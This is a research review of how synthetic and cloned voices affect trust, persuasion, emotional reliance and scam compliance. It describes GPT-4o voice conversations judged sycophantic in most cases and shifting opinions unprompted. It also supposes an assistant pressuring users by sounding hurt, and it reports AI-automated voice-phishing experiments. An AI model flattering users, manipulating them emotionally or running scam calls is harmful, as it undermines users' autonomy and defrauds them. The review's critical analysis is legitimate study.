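Voice cloning allows a closer comparison between people and software because both versions can share a vocal identity. Chen, Pell and Jiang (2025), in *Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?*, recorded eight people reading ten short Mandarin statements about geography and trivia, once confidently and once doubtfully. Huawei's Xiaoyi assistant produced a cloned version of each recording, which brought the total to 320 utterances. Forty listeners rated them on 16 seven-point scales, including trustworthiness, friendliness and speed. The wording of the ten statements was the same in every condition.

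People rated the human recordings higher than the clones on most scales. The gap was 1.36 standard deviations for humanlikeness and 0.60 for both trustworthiness and friendliness. Utterances that sounded more confident also seemed more trustworthy. A rise of one standard deviation in perceived confidence went with a rise in trustworthiness of 0.97 points for the human voices and 1.05 for the clones. Confidence was more strongly linked to friendliness in the clones (0.56 points) than in the human voices (0.21).

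Chen, Pell and Jiang describe these as effects of confident prosody, but they calculated them from listeners' ratings of confidence rather than the tone each speaker adopted. The experiment did vary the tone, so comparing the confident and doubtful recordings directly would give better evidence of cause and effect.

A second analysis, less favourable to the clones, combined the 16 scales into broader dimensions, including "social appeal" (attractive, pleasant and lively) and "vocal expressiveness" (fast, loud, dominant and confident). In the human recordings, each standard deviation of expressiveness was associated with about a fifth of a standard deviation more social appeal, but the clones showed no significant relationship. The researchers think listeners treat AI as an out-group, as they sometimes treat speakers with a foreign accent, and do not expect real social or emotional competence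 from it.

The researchers used principal component analysis, which creates dimensions that have zero correlation across all the recordings taken together. This constraint affects the slope within each group, so the lack of a relationship among the clones is less informative than the difference between clones and humans. That difference could come from listeners' attitudes to AI, as they propose, or from flaws in the cloned speech. The clones did not copy the humans exactly, and their confident readings were lower in pitch. Testing the researchers' out-group explanation would require playing the same recording to everyone and telling only some listeners that it was synthetic.

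### When an emotional tone fits

Listeners can usually recognize emotion in synthetic speech, so when they ignore it, there is usually another reason. In *When Machines Speak with Feeling*, 38 people classified recordings as happy, sad, angry, fearful or neutral. They were right about 73% of the time for a text-to-speech system and 80% for human speakers, compared with 20% for guessing. A synthetic voice that sounds sad can still fail to move listeners if sadness seems out of place.

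MediaPost's *AI Robotic Voices Shut Down Humans* describes nearly 4,500 comparisons of nine text-to-speech models with the original human recordings. Listeners preferred emotion that matched the text and disliked delivery that was flat or overdone. However, the raters were asked to judge how well the emotion and tone suited the text, which accounts for part of this preference. The results are better evidence that people can detect poorly matched delivery than that well-matched delivery changes their minds.

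Evidence from real calls also suggests that the best voice depends on the situation. In *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran five randomized field experiments with 123,946 outbound chatbot calls. Gentle and stern tones both worked better than a coquettish one. This result is hard to explain by warmth or emotional intensity alone, because gentle and stern tones are so different. The voice's apparent age had no overall effect, and its gender mattered only in combination with tone. *The Sound of Persuasion*, a telephone study with 4,300 people, likewise found no overall difference between male and female AI voices.

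The results of Jia and colleagues also varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product, the type of city and whether the call was on a weekday. Some of their comparisons concerned content rather than delivery. For example, they found that affirmative statements worked better than questions.

"Fit" is a plausible explanation for these results, but it can be too flexible, because a researcher with enough customer groups and situations can find some reason why a voice suited one and not another. Zhang's results show how hard it is to state a rule in advance. Participants in the interviews tended to prefer authority for factual questions and emotion for shopping. Yet authority produced its largest increase in choices in the shopping task, and an emotional voice was just as effective as an authoritative one at getting people to choose false information. More emotion is not reliably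 more persuasive, and nobody has yet shown how to predict the right amount for a new situation.

### Ratings and behaviour

Most of these experiments asked people to rate a voice or a message, because ratings are easy to collect. A rating of trust or liking can substitute for a measure of behaviour only if both change together when the delivery changes, and in Zhang's question-answering scenario they did not. The friendly voice increased the share of people who chose false information by 21 percentage points but reduced trust in false claims by half a point. The emotional voice tripled the share who chose false information, while trust in the climate claims rose by only 0.23. A researcher with only the trust ratings would have concluded that the friendly voice was counterproductive and the emotional one nearly harmless. The choices and ratings concerned different topics, so this is not a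 clean test, but it is a reason not to assume that ratings predict choices.

People's stated preferences may be no better as a guide. Twenty of the 36 participants favoured passionate and enthusiastic voices for shopping, but the authoritative voice had the most striking effect on which product they chose.

*Calming Robot Pitches?* (2026) found a similar gap between how a voice sounds and how it affects listeners. In preliminary work, adults tended to hear lower-pitched synthetic voices as less stressed, but in the main experiment, changing the pitch of a robot's voice had no effect on children's stress. The two parts differed in several ways, since the adults heard pitch changes of 20 Hz and the children heard changes of 35 Hz from a robot with a face and body.

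Experiments that record a decision give stronger evidence about behaviour. In their second study, with 594 people, Leschanowsky and colleagues changed the speed of only two words in a spoken permission request, "Accept" and "Decline". The changes shifted decisions towards acceptance, although a designer might expect to steer people towards either answer by slowing down that word to emphasize it. The researchers concluded that the effect was harder to control than they had predicted. They also cite work by Dubiel and colleagues in which the naturalness of a synthetic voice influenced people's choices, often without their noticing. Asking listeners whether a voice had influenced them would miss such effects, and a general rating of its trustworthiness might miss a change confined to two words.

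## Trials of live spoken conversation with AI

Researchers can fix the model, its instructions and its voice before a live conversation, but not the transcript. For example, a customer who gets a phone call from a bank warning that their account is closing can ask why, and an urgent voice may prompt a different question from a calm one.

This changes what an experiment on delivery measures. Let C(d) stand for the words that a conversation ends up containing when the AI speaks with delivery d. If researchers assign people at random to an urgent or a calm voice, the experiment estimates

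Y(C(urgent), urgent) − Y(C(calm), calm).

The difference includes both the direct effect of the sound and the effect of any words that changed because of it. This makes it harder to interpret than a matched-text result, but closer to what happens when a company gives its assistant a new voice.

### Ten minutes on feminism

Frantzi and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 616 people in the UK. Three groups talked with an AI for up to 12 minutes. A control group instead recorded a short statement of their own views, to separate the AI's effect from the effect of thinking about the topic. Before and afterwards, everyone rated feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far).

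The researchers told the model which side to support in two of the groups and asked it to "maintain your stance, if tenable". They gave it no position in the third, non-directive group. They never told the model to persuade anyone. In all three groups, GPT-4o wrote replies of up to 125 tokens and the same text-to-speech model read them aloud. Participants could interrupt. The conversations averaged 10.4 minutes and about 1,300 words.

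| Group | People | Average before | Average after | Effect compared with control (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 164 | 4.57 | 4.35 | |
| AI: "not far enough" | 151 | 4.79 | 3.66 | −0.96 (−1.29 to −0.64) |
| AI: "too far" | 137 | 4.90 | 5.07 | +0.38 (0.14 to 0.62) |
| AI: non-directive | 164 | 4.60 | 4.05 | −0.37 (−0.66 to −0.09) |

The last column comes from a regression that adjusts for people's first answers, and its figures are for someone who started at the midpoint of the scale. The control group's average also fell, by 0.22 points, so without that comparison the "too far" conversations would seem to have had only about half their estimated effect.

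First answers had a standard deviation of 2.68, so the largest effect is about 0.36 standard deviations and the other two are about 0.14. The model moved opinions even in the non-directive group, where it had no position to argue for. Frantzi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o leaned towards "not far enough" as a result of its training.

The "not far enough" conversations had the most effect on people who disagreed with that position. According to the regression, someone who started at 8 would move down about 1.7 points, and someone who started at 2 only 0.2. People near the bottom of the scale had less room to move, but the results were similar when the researchers left out those with the most extreme first answers.

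GPT-4o also made a better case for "not far enough" than for "too far". The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to code the transcripts, and it agreed with a human coder on about 92% of judgements in a test set of 19. By this coding, GPT-4o introduced new facts or examples in 98% of the "not far enough" conversations and 88% of the "too far" ones. When arguing "too far", it hedged in 89% of conversations and dodged an argument by changing the subject in 55%, roughly twice as often as in either of the other groups. GPT-4o responded to the original reasoning of 92% of the people who shared its assigned view, but only 24.5% of those who opposed it.

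These differences in content probably explain much of the gap between the two effects. Frantzi and colleagues add that there may be fewer coherent, widely accepted arguments for "too far", in which case a different model might have had the same difficulty.

Dropout makes the estimates less certain. About 29% of the people who passed the first attention check are missing from the analysis, which the researchers attribute mostly to technical problems. The difference in dropout rates between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064). The researchers also measured opinions only immediately after the conversation, so the shifts may have faded within days.

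### Feeling persuaded

Frantzi and colleagues counted a conversation with GPT-4o as sycophantic if the model put rapport ahead of challenge, for example by praising the user repeatedly or dropping an objection when the user resisted. A conversation could count even if the model disagreed with the user. They classified 98% of the non-directive conversations as sycophantic, and 87% in each of the other two AI groups.

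On scales from 0 to 10, people who had sycophantic conversations rated the AI's arguments 2.65 points closer to their own beliefs, their feelings afterwards 1.90 points more positive, and the conversation 1.70 points more persuasive. But sycophancy had no detectable relationship with opinion change (estimate −0.05 points, standard error 0.25).

This null result is weaker than the contrast suggests. Only about 40 of the 452 conversations were free of sycophancy, so the data are compatible with an effect of nearly half a point in either direction. If the regression used the raw 0-to-10 opinion as its outcome, as the main analysis did, sycophancy that helped the model argue for either side would raise some ratings and lower others, and these changes could cancel out. The researchers also did not assign sycophancy at random.

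There is stronger evidence that people misjudge how much they have been persuaded. Participants in the three AI groups rated their conversations about equally persuasive, even though the effect in one group was more than twice as large as in the others. A developer who asked users how persuasive they found the assistant would have missed that difference.

The coders worked from transcripts, so these findings concern only what was said. The voice may have added to the pleasant feelings, but the trial could not isolate its effect because every participant who talked with the AI heard the same voice.

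### Trials that vary the voice

That voice was Alloy, one of OpenAI's built-in voices, and it followed a default instruction to "speak in a cheerful positive tone". The trial didn't include a flat or serious voice, or a written version of the conversation, for comparison. It therefore shows that a spoken AI can persuade people, but not that speech makes it more persuasive. People who read the same arguments might have changed their views as much, or more. Frantzi and colleagues conclude that the effects found in text research persist in voice conversations, which is reasonable if they don't mean that the effects are larger. Comparing the trial with the large text-only studies of AI persuasion can't settle whether they are, because those studies used different topics, models and participants.

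The cheerful tone could also have affected the two sides differently, since it may suit a hopeful argument for further progress better than a complaint that a movement has gone too far. The trial cannot show whether this happened because it used only one tone.

The researchers could easily have added a second tone. GPT-4o produced only text, so they would have needed to change only the instruction to the text-to-speech model. Both versions would have opened with the same line, an invitation to discuss feminism. The conversations might then have diverged, because people may argue more with a stern voice than with a cheerful one. Comparing the two versions would have measured the total effect of the tone, including its effect on the words.

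*The Sound of Persuasion*, an experiment from Brigham Young University, used this kind of design to study vocal identity. Its 4,300 participants talked by phone with AI agents that tried to change their views on an assigned political topic. The experiment gave every agent the same prompt and a randomly assigned male or female voice.

Earlier studies had consistently found gender gaps in political persuasion, but the cause was hard to identify because men and women tend to differ in how they argue as well as how they sound. With AI agents, the researchers could change the speaker's apparent gender while keeping its rhetorical strategy the same.

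Male and female voices were equally persuasive overall, but female voices, unlike male voices, were less persuasive when they took positions that conflicted with gender stereotypes. An average across topics can hide a penalty like this. If a female voice moved opinions 2 points less than a male voice on a quarter of topics and two-thirds of a point more on the rest, the overall difference would be zero, but the choice of voice would still matter for a campaign on a single topic.

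The agents shared a prompt but didn't necessarily say the same words. If people interrupted the female voices more often, for example, those agents would have finished fewer of their arguments. That would still be an effect of the voice, but it would have worked partly through what the agents said. The experiment also provides little evidence about affective voice control, because it varied who seemed to be speaking, not their emotion or manner of speaking.

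### A month of daily conversation

In the longest trial, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, people in the United States used ChatGPT for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The trial compared a neutral voice with an expressive one. It provides evidence about emotional reliance, which means depending on an AI system for comfort or company to a degree that may harm the user. It did not measure persuasion.

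The final sample was 981 people with an average age of 40, and about 70% of them had never used ChatGPT's voice mode. The researchers asked them to talk with the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they chose. A person in the personal group might reflect on what they were grateful for, while one in the non-personal group might plan a trip to Paris.

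Four questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with friends and family, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, such as losing sleep over it. One item on the dependence scale asked people how much they agreed that losing access to the chatbot would be unbearable.

| | Text | Neutral voice | Expressive voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average use per day | 4.35 minutes | 5.56 minutes | 6.16 minutes |
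| Loneliness (1 to 4), compared with text | | −0.040 | −0.034 |
| Contact with people (0 to 5), compared with text | | +0.012 | +0.030 |
| Emotional dependence (1 to 5), compared with text | | −0.074 | −0.114 |
| Problematic use (1 to 5), compared with text | | −0.029 | −0.041 |
| Chatbot messages that showed empathy | 47% | 29% | 43% |

People spent the most time with the expressive voice, about 11% more than with the neutral voice. That difference was 36 seconds a day, or roughly 17 minutes over the month. The difference between text and voice is less certain because the researchers had to estimate how long people spent typing and reading.

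The four questionnaire results are adjusted for starting scores and time spent with the chatbot. After this adjustment, people who used either voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. If a more human-sounding chatbot created more attachment, one would expect the opposite. The largest difference, 0.114 points of dependence, is only about 0.16 standard deviations.

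Comparing the expressive voice with the neutral one is more relevant to expressive delivery. The two voices differed by 0.04 points on dependence and by about 0.01 on loneliness and problematic use. The trial therefore gives no sign that the expressive voice made people more dependent than the neutral one, though several features of the design and analysis could hide such an effect.

### Problems in reading the result

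The two voices used different words. The researchers instructed the expressive version to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and to reflect the user's emotions. They told the neutral version to be "formal, composed, and efficient" and to keep the interaction professional and distant. As a result, empathy appeared in 43% of the expressive version's messages and 29% of the neutral version's. People made more small talk with the expressive voice and asked the neutral one for more advice and explanations. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts make it hard to separate tone from content.

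Adjusting for time may also remove part of the effect. If an expressive voice makes people use the chatbot longer, and longer use makes them more dependent, then comparing people with equal usage leaves out that added dependence. In this trial, each standard deviation of extra daily use was associated with 0.106 more points of dependence. If the expressive-voice group had used the chatbot a full standard deviation more than the text group, the added dependence would almost cancel the group's 0.114-point advantage. The adjustment assumes that heavy use causes dependence, but becoming dependent may also lead people to use the chatbot more.

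Another difficulty is that the researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of conversations, because the questions make little sense to someone who has not yet used the chatbot. If a captivating voice increased either one in the first few days, the baseline score would already include that effect, and adjusting for the baseline would remove it from the results.

The regression also appears to count each participant five times. Its table lists 981 observations, but it has 4,896 residual degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of observations minus the number of quantities estimated), which matches 981 people with five rows each, minus nine coefficients. If each person's final score appears in all five rows, the standard errors are too small by a factor of about 2.2, the square root of 5. After correction, the expressive voice would still differ from text on dependence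 by about 2.5 standard errors, which is statistically significant. The differences in loneliness would be only 1.1 and 1.3 standard errors, which could easily occur by chance.

In a second statistical model in the same paper, which uses everyone's weekly scores, neither voice differed significantly from text on any of the four outcomes. There is therefore little evidence that voice reduces loneliness. There is somewhat more evidence that an expressive voice produces less dependence than text, but that result depends on which statistical model is used.

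Fang and colleagues also report that the advantages of voice faded among heavy users. Their figures support this mainly for the neutral voice. It was linked to slightly less problematic use than text at average daily use, but this advantage disappeared at about one standard deviation above the average, and beyond that point the neutral voice was linked to more problematic use than text. The gaps between the expressive voice and text barely changed with usage. The study did not assign people to heavy use, so those who talked longest to a formal, distant chatbot may have differed from other participants to begin with.

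Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis. The researchers excluded those who missed too many daily tasks or used the chatbot too little. If more people dropped out of one voice group because they found the voice dull or irritating, those who remained in that group would be unusually tolerant of it.

The researchers randomly assigned each person in the voice groups a male-sounding voice, Ember, or a female-sounding one, Sol. In an exploratory analysis, people whose chatbot sounded like the opposite gender finished the month lonelier, by 0.17 points, and more dependent, by 0.16. Those differences are larger than any difference between the expressive and neutral voices. However, the researchers tested many personal characteristics and perceptions, so a few relationships were likely to appear by chance. A new trial could easily repeat this comparison while keeping the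 chatbot's wording more consistent.

### Who people want to talk to

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) is a reanalysis of data from the same 981 people. It compares whom they wanted to talk to about personal issues at the start and end of the month. Participants could choose more than one option. The share who chose AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who chose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

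The change depended on the topic of conversation:

| Assigned topic | Chose AI, before | Chose AI, after | Change in share choosing a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | −10.3 points |
| Free choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | −5.4 points |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.5 points |

Every group in the trial used a chatbot, so the overall rise could partly reflect the season or outside events. The differences between topics are stronger evidence because participants were randomly assigned to them. Talking about personal matters with an AI made people more willing to do it again, while planning holidays or explaining inflation to a child did not.

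Shi and colleagues' main analysis compares topics, not voices, so it doesn't link the shift to an expressive voice. Some of their other findings make a simple link less likely. People were more likely to prefer AI at the end if it had often validated their feelings or shown empathy, after adjusting for their earlier preference, topic and mode of conversation. Both behaviours were most common in text, but they were more common with the expressive voice than with the neutral one. This could give the expressive voice an advantage over the neutral one, but at least part of that advantage would come from its words.

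Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments in which people spent five minutes typing about an emotional experience to either an AI or a stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had typed to the AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had typed to a stranger. This shift in preference occurred without any voice, even among people who had originally wanted a human.

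Preferring AI is different from depending on it emotionally, however. In Fang and colleagues' analysis, the personal-topic group scored slightly lower on emotional dependence than the free-choice group, but its preference for AI rose by at least as much. Someone can find a chatbot useful for talking through a problem and still feel able to cope without it. Both measures are self-reported, and Shi and colleagues did not track whom participants actually turned to when something went wrong.

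### From reliance to influence

Emotional reliance is a possible harm in itself, but it could also make later persuasion easier, most simply by increasing exposure. An assistant has many more chances to recommend a product or a political view to someone who talks to it every evening than to someone who uses it once a month, and small effects could add up.

Trust is another possible route. A person who has confided in a voice for months may accept its advice with less scrutiny. In the 28-day trial, people who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it. But the researchers measured trust only at the end, so they can't tell whether trust led to dependence, the reverse, or something else led to both.

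Reliance could also leave the user with fewer people who might disagree with the AI. If a man discusses a risky investment only with his assistant, nobody else can warn him that it sounds like a scam. Shi and colleagues' results make this more plausible, since the preference for human company fell as the preference for AI rose. At the extreme, a system could use the relationship to pressure the user, for instance by sounding hurt whenever the user rejects its advice. Someone who fears losing the companion may comply without being convinced.

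Liking an assistant may not make people believe it. In the feminism trial, flattery went with warmer feelings but no detectable change in opinion, although the trial could have missed a modest effect. Regular users may also learn where an assistant tends to be wrong, and people can depend on an assistant for company without respecting its judgement about politics or money.

None of these trials directly tested whether reliance on an AI makes people easier to persuade. Frantzi and colleagues measured opinions after a single conversation, before reliance had time to develop. Fang and colleagues measured reliance after a month but did not test its effect on persuasion. OpenAI has also studied persuasion by voice and emotional reliance separately.

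A suitable experiment would assign people to an expressive or a neutral voice for several weeks, then have everyone hear the same recommendation in the same words and voice. If the people who had used the expressive voice followed the recommendation more often, the earlier relationship would be the likely reason. The experiment would still need to separate reliance from familiarity, perhaps by having half of each group hear the recommendation in an unfamiliar voice.

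In the 28-day trial, people in the non-personal group spent some of their sessions discussing whether recycling helps against climate change and whether to support local or overseas charities. Asking their opinion on each issue before and after the conversation would have shown whether opinions moved more with one voice than the other, and whether they moved more in the fourth week than in the first.

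## Experiments with cloned voices and simulated scam calls

Cloning a familiar voice influences people differently from making a voice more expressive. When a stranger phones about a bank account, the customer has to decide whether the caller is really from the bank, and an urgent or confident tone may sway that decision. If the caller sounds like the customer's daughter, the caller's identity seems clear within a few words, before the caller has made any argument. The customer then responds to whatever comes next with the trust and obligation built up over years. Relying on a familiar voice was sensible until people could copy voices cheaply.

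For a clone to work this way, the listener has to accept the voice and then grant the request. Most experiments have measured only the first step. Suppose that a share r of listeners take the clone for the real person, that a share a of them comply, and that a share b of everyone else complies. Overall compliance is then

r × a + (1 − r) × b.

Suppose 30% of listeners who believe a cloned voice is real comply with the caller's request, compared with 10% of those who don't. A better clone that raises the share of listeners fooled from 60% to 80% would then increase overall compliance from 22% to 26%. If both groups complied at the same rate, even fooling every listener would not change compliance. A listening test estimates the share of listeners fooled, but researchers need a test of behaviour to estimate the two compliance rates.

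### Taking a clone for the real speaker

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service from ElevenLabs and tested the clones on 604 listeners. In one of their two experiments, 304 people heard pairs of short recordings with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not tell them that some of the voices might be synthetic.

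The median listener heard a single speaker in every pair of recordings from the same person, in 83% of pairs where one recording was a clone, and in 11% of pairs from two different people with similar voices. Only 27% of listeners accepted every clone they heard as the same speaker, compared with 59% who accepted every pair of real recordings from one person.

These listeners had never met the speakers and were comparing one short clip with another. A parent has a much richer memory of a child's voice and might notice a wrong vowel or an unfamiliar rhythm. There is some evidence that familiarity makes people more critical. In *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices*, people rated clones of a friend's voice about the same as or lower than real recordings for trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence, whereas strangers tended to rate the clones higher. Friends also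 rated clones higher when they sounded more like the speaker.

The 83% figure could therefore be too high for close relatives. It could also be too low for a phone call, because someone who expects to hear from a relative does not usually compare the voice with a second recording. People also make mistakes about human speakers. In *Listeners are biased towards voices of young speakers and female speakers*, listeners leaned towards hearing two young speakers, or two women, as the same person.

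### Telling a clone from a human recording

In the other experiment by Barrington and colleagues, 300 people heard one recording at a time and judged whether it was real or generated, which is a separate task from recognizing the speaker. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with 50% for guessing. About one listener in five did no better than guessing on the clones. The participants had heard examples of both kinds beforehand, unlike people answering a phone call.

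Longer clips led to more accurate judgements. The average clip lasted only about five seconds, so a listener might judge more accurately in a full conversation, although they would also have to follow what was being said.

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) tested whether synthetic voices could sound more human than real ones, as some generated faces look more human than photographs of real faces. They used recordings of 40 people, clones of those people's voices, and 40 generic voices that ElevenLabs' software generated without copying a specific person. One group of 50 listeners heard the real and generic voices, a second heard the real and cloned voices, and a third heard all three types.

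In a much larger study, Müller and Choong's *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) used an online game to collect 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players, who heard speech from 138 synthesis systems mixed with real recordings.

| Experiment | Synthetic voices | Human recordings judged human | Synthetic voices judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Clones | 67% | 39% |
| Lavan and colleagues, first group | Generic | 81% | 41% |
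| Lavan and colleagues, second group | Clones | 62% | 58% |
| Lavan and colleagues, third group | Clones | 72% | 70% |
| Lavan and colleagues, third group | Generic | 72% | 39% |
| Müller and Choong | 138 systems | 64% | 29% |

Lavan and colleagues found no sign that clones sounded more human than real people, but their second group of listeners could barely tell the two apart. The researchers measured this ability with d′ ("d-prime"), which is zero when listeners cannot distinguish two categories. It averaged 1.30 for the generic voices and 0.10 for the clones. At those scores, a listener with no bias towards either answer would be right about 74% of the time for the generic voices and 52% for the clones.

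The clones made by Lavan and colleagues passed as human far more often than those made by Barrington and colleagues. The two teams prepared their recordings differently. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from both the human and synthetic recordings, which may have made the real people sound less human and the task harder than with unedited speech.

Listeners' judgments also depended on the other voices in the test. They judged the same 40 human recordings to be human 81% of the time when the other voices were generic, but only 62% of the time when the other voices were clones. An accuracy figure therefore applies to a particular mixture of voices and does not measure a fixed human ability.

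Listeners rated how trustworthy each voice sounded, on a scale from 0 to 100, before they learned that any were synthetic, so the ratings do not show that people trust a voice they know to be artificial. The generic voices scored 57.9 and the human voices 53.8, even though listeners later found the generic voices fairly easy to identify as synthetic. The clones scored 58.9 and the human voices 57.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the Mandarin experiment by Chen, Pell and Jiang, clones seemed clearly less trustworthy than the original speakers, so the cloning system or the language may affect the result.

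### Suspicion of real voices

Müller and Choong compared their results with those from a 2021 version of the same game. Players' accuracy on fake speech hardly changed (72.9% to 71.2%), but their accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. The researchers conclude that people have grown more suspicious of speech in general, rather than worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech.

In the second study, players probably found it harder to tell real speech from fake, as well as being more suspicious. If they had only become readier to answer "fake", they would have caught more of the fakes, about 80% by a standard signal-detection calculation, but they caught 71%. Some of the change could come from the recordings, because that study used new audio. Detection also varied widely between systems. Players caught 61% of the fakes from commercial services, about the same as the listeners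 in Barrington and colleagues' study, but over 75% of those from some older designs.

Practice appears to help a little. Players were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds and 71% after more than 15 rounds with immediate feedback, although those who kept playing may have been better to begin with. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic voices but did not make their answers more accurate.

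In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), 47 people marked the parts of each recording that they thought were synthetic. They did worse than chance at detecting fully synthetic speech and were overconfident. Changing the context, for example by adding labels about a recording's origin or priming listeners emotionally, made no significant difference to detection. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) also concludes that people cannot reliably identify synthetic speech by ear under realistic conditions.

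### Older listeners, telephone sound and urgent speech

Young adults listening to clean audio may be better at recognizing computer-generated speech than the average person on a phone. Herrmann and Cui (2025), in *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function*, compared 58 adults aged 22 to 38 with 60 aged 54 to 79. The older group mistook computer-generated sentences for human speech more often, by about 0.7 standard deviations, but the groups did not differ in their judgements of real speech.

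Herrmann and Cui suspected that hearing loss was responsible, since people tend to lose high frequencies first. They removed all sound above about 4 kHz for roughly half of the listeners. The filter had no clear effect on anyone's ability to tell the two kinds of speech apart, but each combination of age and sound quality had only 26 to 32 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Traditional telephone lines cut off at a slightly lower frequency, so the result also gives a rough idea of how people would do on the phone, though real calls add noise and compression. The voices came from WaveNet, an older Google system, and were not clones.

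In a second experiment, with 161 people, listeners who were better at identifying emotions from tone of voice were also better at spotting synthetic speech, even after adjusting for age, hearing and experience with voice assistants. This suggests that listeners use prosody to detect synthetic speech. Older adults did worse on both tasks. An older person might therefore be less likely to notice that a distressed voice is synthetic, but also less affected by the distress in it. Participants didn't have to respond to a request, so the experiment can't show which of these effects matters more.

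Müller and Choong found no meaningful trend with age, but their age brackets stopped at 49, so their finding does not contradict this result. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* describes an earlier study of German-speaking adults aged 18 to 64, which also found that the older participants were less likely to detect AI-generated audio.

Only one of these detection experiments varied tone within a scam setting, and it was small. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people the openings of simulated scam calls. For each of four scenarios, a human speaker and a generic synthetic voice read the same words, once calmly and once urgently. More listeners chose "human" than "AI" for all four urgent synthetic clips, but for only two of the four calm ones. Many said they took expressive or hesitant speech as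 a sign of a real person.

In two scenarios, urgency reversed listeners' verdict on whether the voice was human, which fits the idea that an emotional tone makes a synthetic voice more believable. The evidence is weak, though, because both scenarios used the same synthetic voice, and in a third, urgency reduced the share who thought the voice was human from 73% to 59%. Bhatti and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 37.5%, which they describe as below chance, but they counted every "unsure" as a wrong answer. They did not ask whether listeners would do what the caller wanted.

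### A scam experiment with 4,100 people

The largest study of whether people say they would comply with a scam call is *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026). Voice phishing is the use of phone calls to trick people into giving up money or information. The team, mainly from Harvard and Meta, recruited 4,100 adults in the United States and randomly assigned each to one of 37 conditions. Each person heard one recording or read one transcript, then rated the caller and said whether they would comply. The researchers also interviewed 12 people.

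The compliance was hypothetical. Participants did not receive a call, could not reply to the caller and had nothing to lose. People may overestimate their caution in a survey, because a live caller can apply pressure and answer objections. They may also underestimate it, because many would not pick up a real call or would hang up before hearing the request.

The recordings came from Llama Full Duplex, Sesame, Gemini, OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, Play.AI and ElevenLabs. In ordinary conversations with no scam, listeners rated Sesame as significantly more human-like than Llama, Gemini and OpenAI's system, but not significantly more than Play.AI or ElevenLabs. Sesame was the only standard voice whose rating did not differ significantly from a human speaker's. A cloned ElevenLabs voice also matched the human level.

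A scam setting made people rate the caller as less persuasive, trustworthy and human-like, and feel less positive about the caller, whether they heard a recording or read a transcript. The request itself must therefore account for much of the reaction. Content can also change how human a voice seems, which is a problem for any study that rates voices on neutral sentences and applies the scores to scams.

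Across the five scam scenarios, 16.5% of people said that they would comply or were unsure. The share who gave a definite yes was smaller. The scenarios varied widely:

| Scenario | Would comply or unsure |
|---|---|
| Sister in distress, cloned voice | 36.1% |
| Request for a donation, human voice | 32.6% |
| Call about a grandmother and the police, human voice | 24.1% |
| Call from a card company | about 10% |

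The last figure is an estimate from the reported odds ratio of 5.33 for compliance in the sister scenario compared with the card scenario.

The experiment cannot show that voice cloning produced the 36.1% result. The researchers played recordings to thousands of strangers, who could not each hear their own sister's voice and had to imagine the relationship. The scenario therefore mostly tested the appeal of a relative in trouble. A human stranger asking for a donation did almost as well. With an average of about 111 people per condition, chance could easily produce the 3.5-point gap between the two.

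The comparison between AI and human callers has the same limitation. The researchers report that some systems, particularly Sesame, were rated about as persuasive as human voices. For compliance, the difference between two groups of 111 people with rates near 16.5% would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way. A comparison of this size could therefore miss a sizeable advantage or disadvantage for human callers.

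Perceived persuasiveness was the best predictor of compliance, whether people thought the caller was human or AI. As with Van Zant and Berger's confidence ratings, the causation may be reversed, since someone inclined to say yes would naturally rate the caller as persuasive. The ratings also do not separate delivery from content.

Heiding and colleagues conclude that AI scam calls are dangerous at present mainly because they are cheap, rather than because they are superhumanly persuasive. They estimate that human callers on US wages would lose money, while some AI systems would earn slightly more than they cost to run. That estimate is sensitive to how closely survey answers match behaviour, but the reasoning does not require a synthetic voice to be better than a human one, because even a low success rate can cause a great deal of harm if calls are cheap enough.

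### From "cannot tell" to "will comply"

The results of Heiding and colleagues show that people who cannot detect a fake voice are not automatically vulnerable to fraud, although studies of voice clones often warn that they are. Listeners correctly identified the AI voices 70.3% of the time, but they recognized the human callers as human only 24% to 46% of the time, depending on the condition. They took most of the real people for machines too, so they could hardly tell the two apart, yet more than four-fifths of participants said they would refuse.

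A listener can refuse a call because the request itself is suspicious. A customer who knows that banks never ask for passwords by phone has the same reason to refuse whether the caller is a human, a machine or a perfect clone of the branch manager's voice. Some interviewees were suspicious of the AI voices themselves and were less wary of the same words as text.

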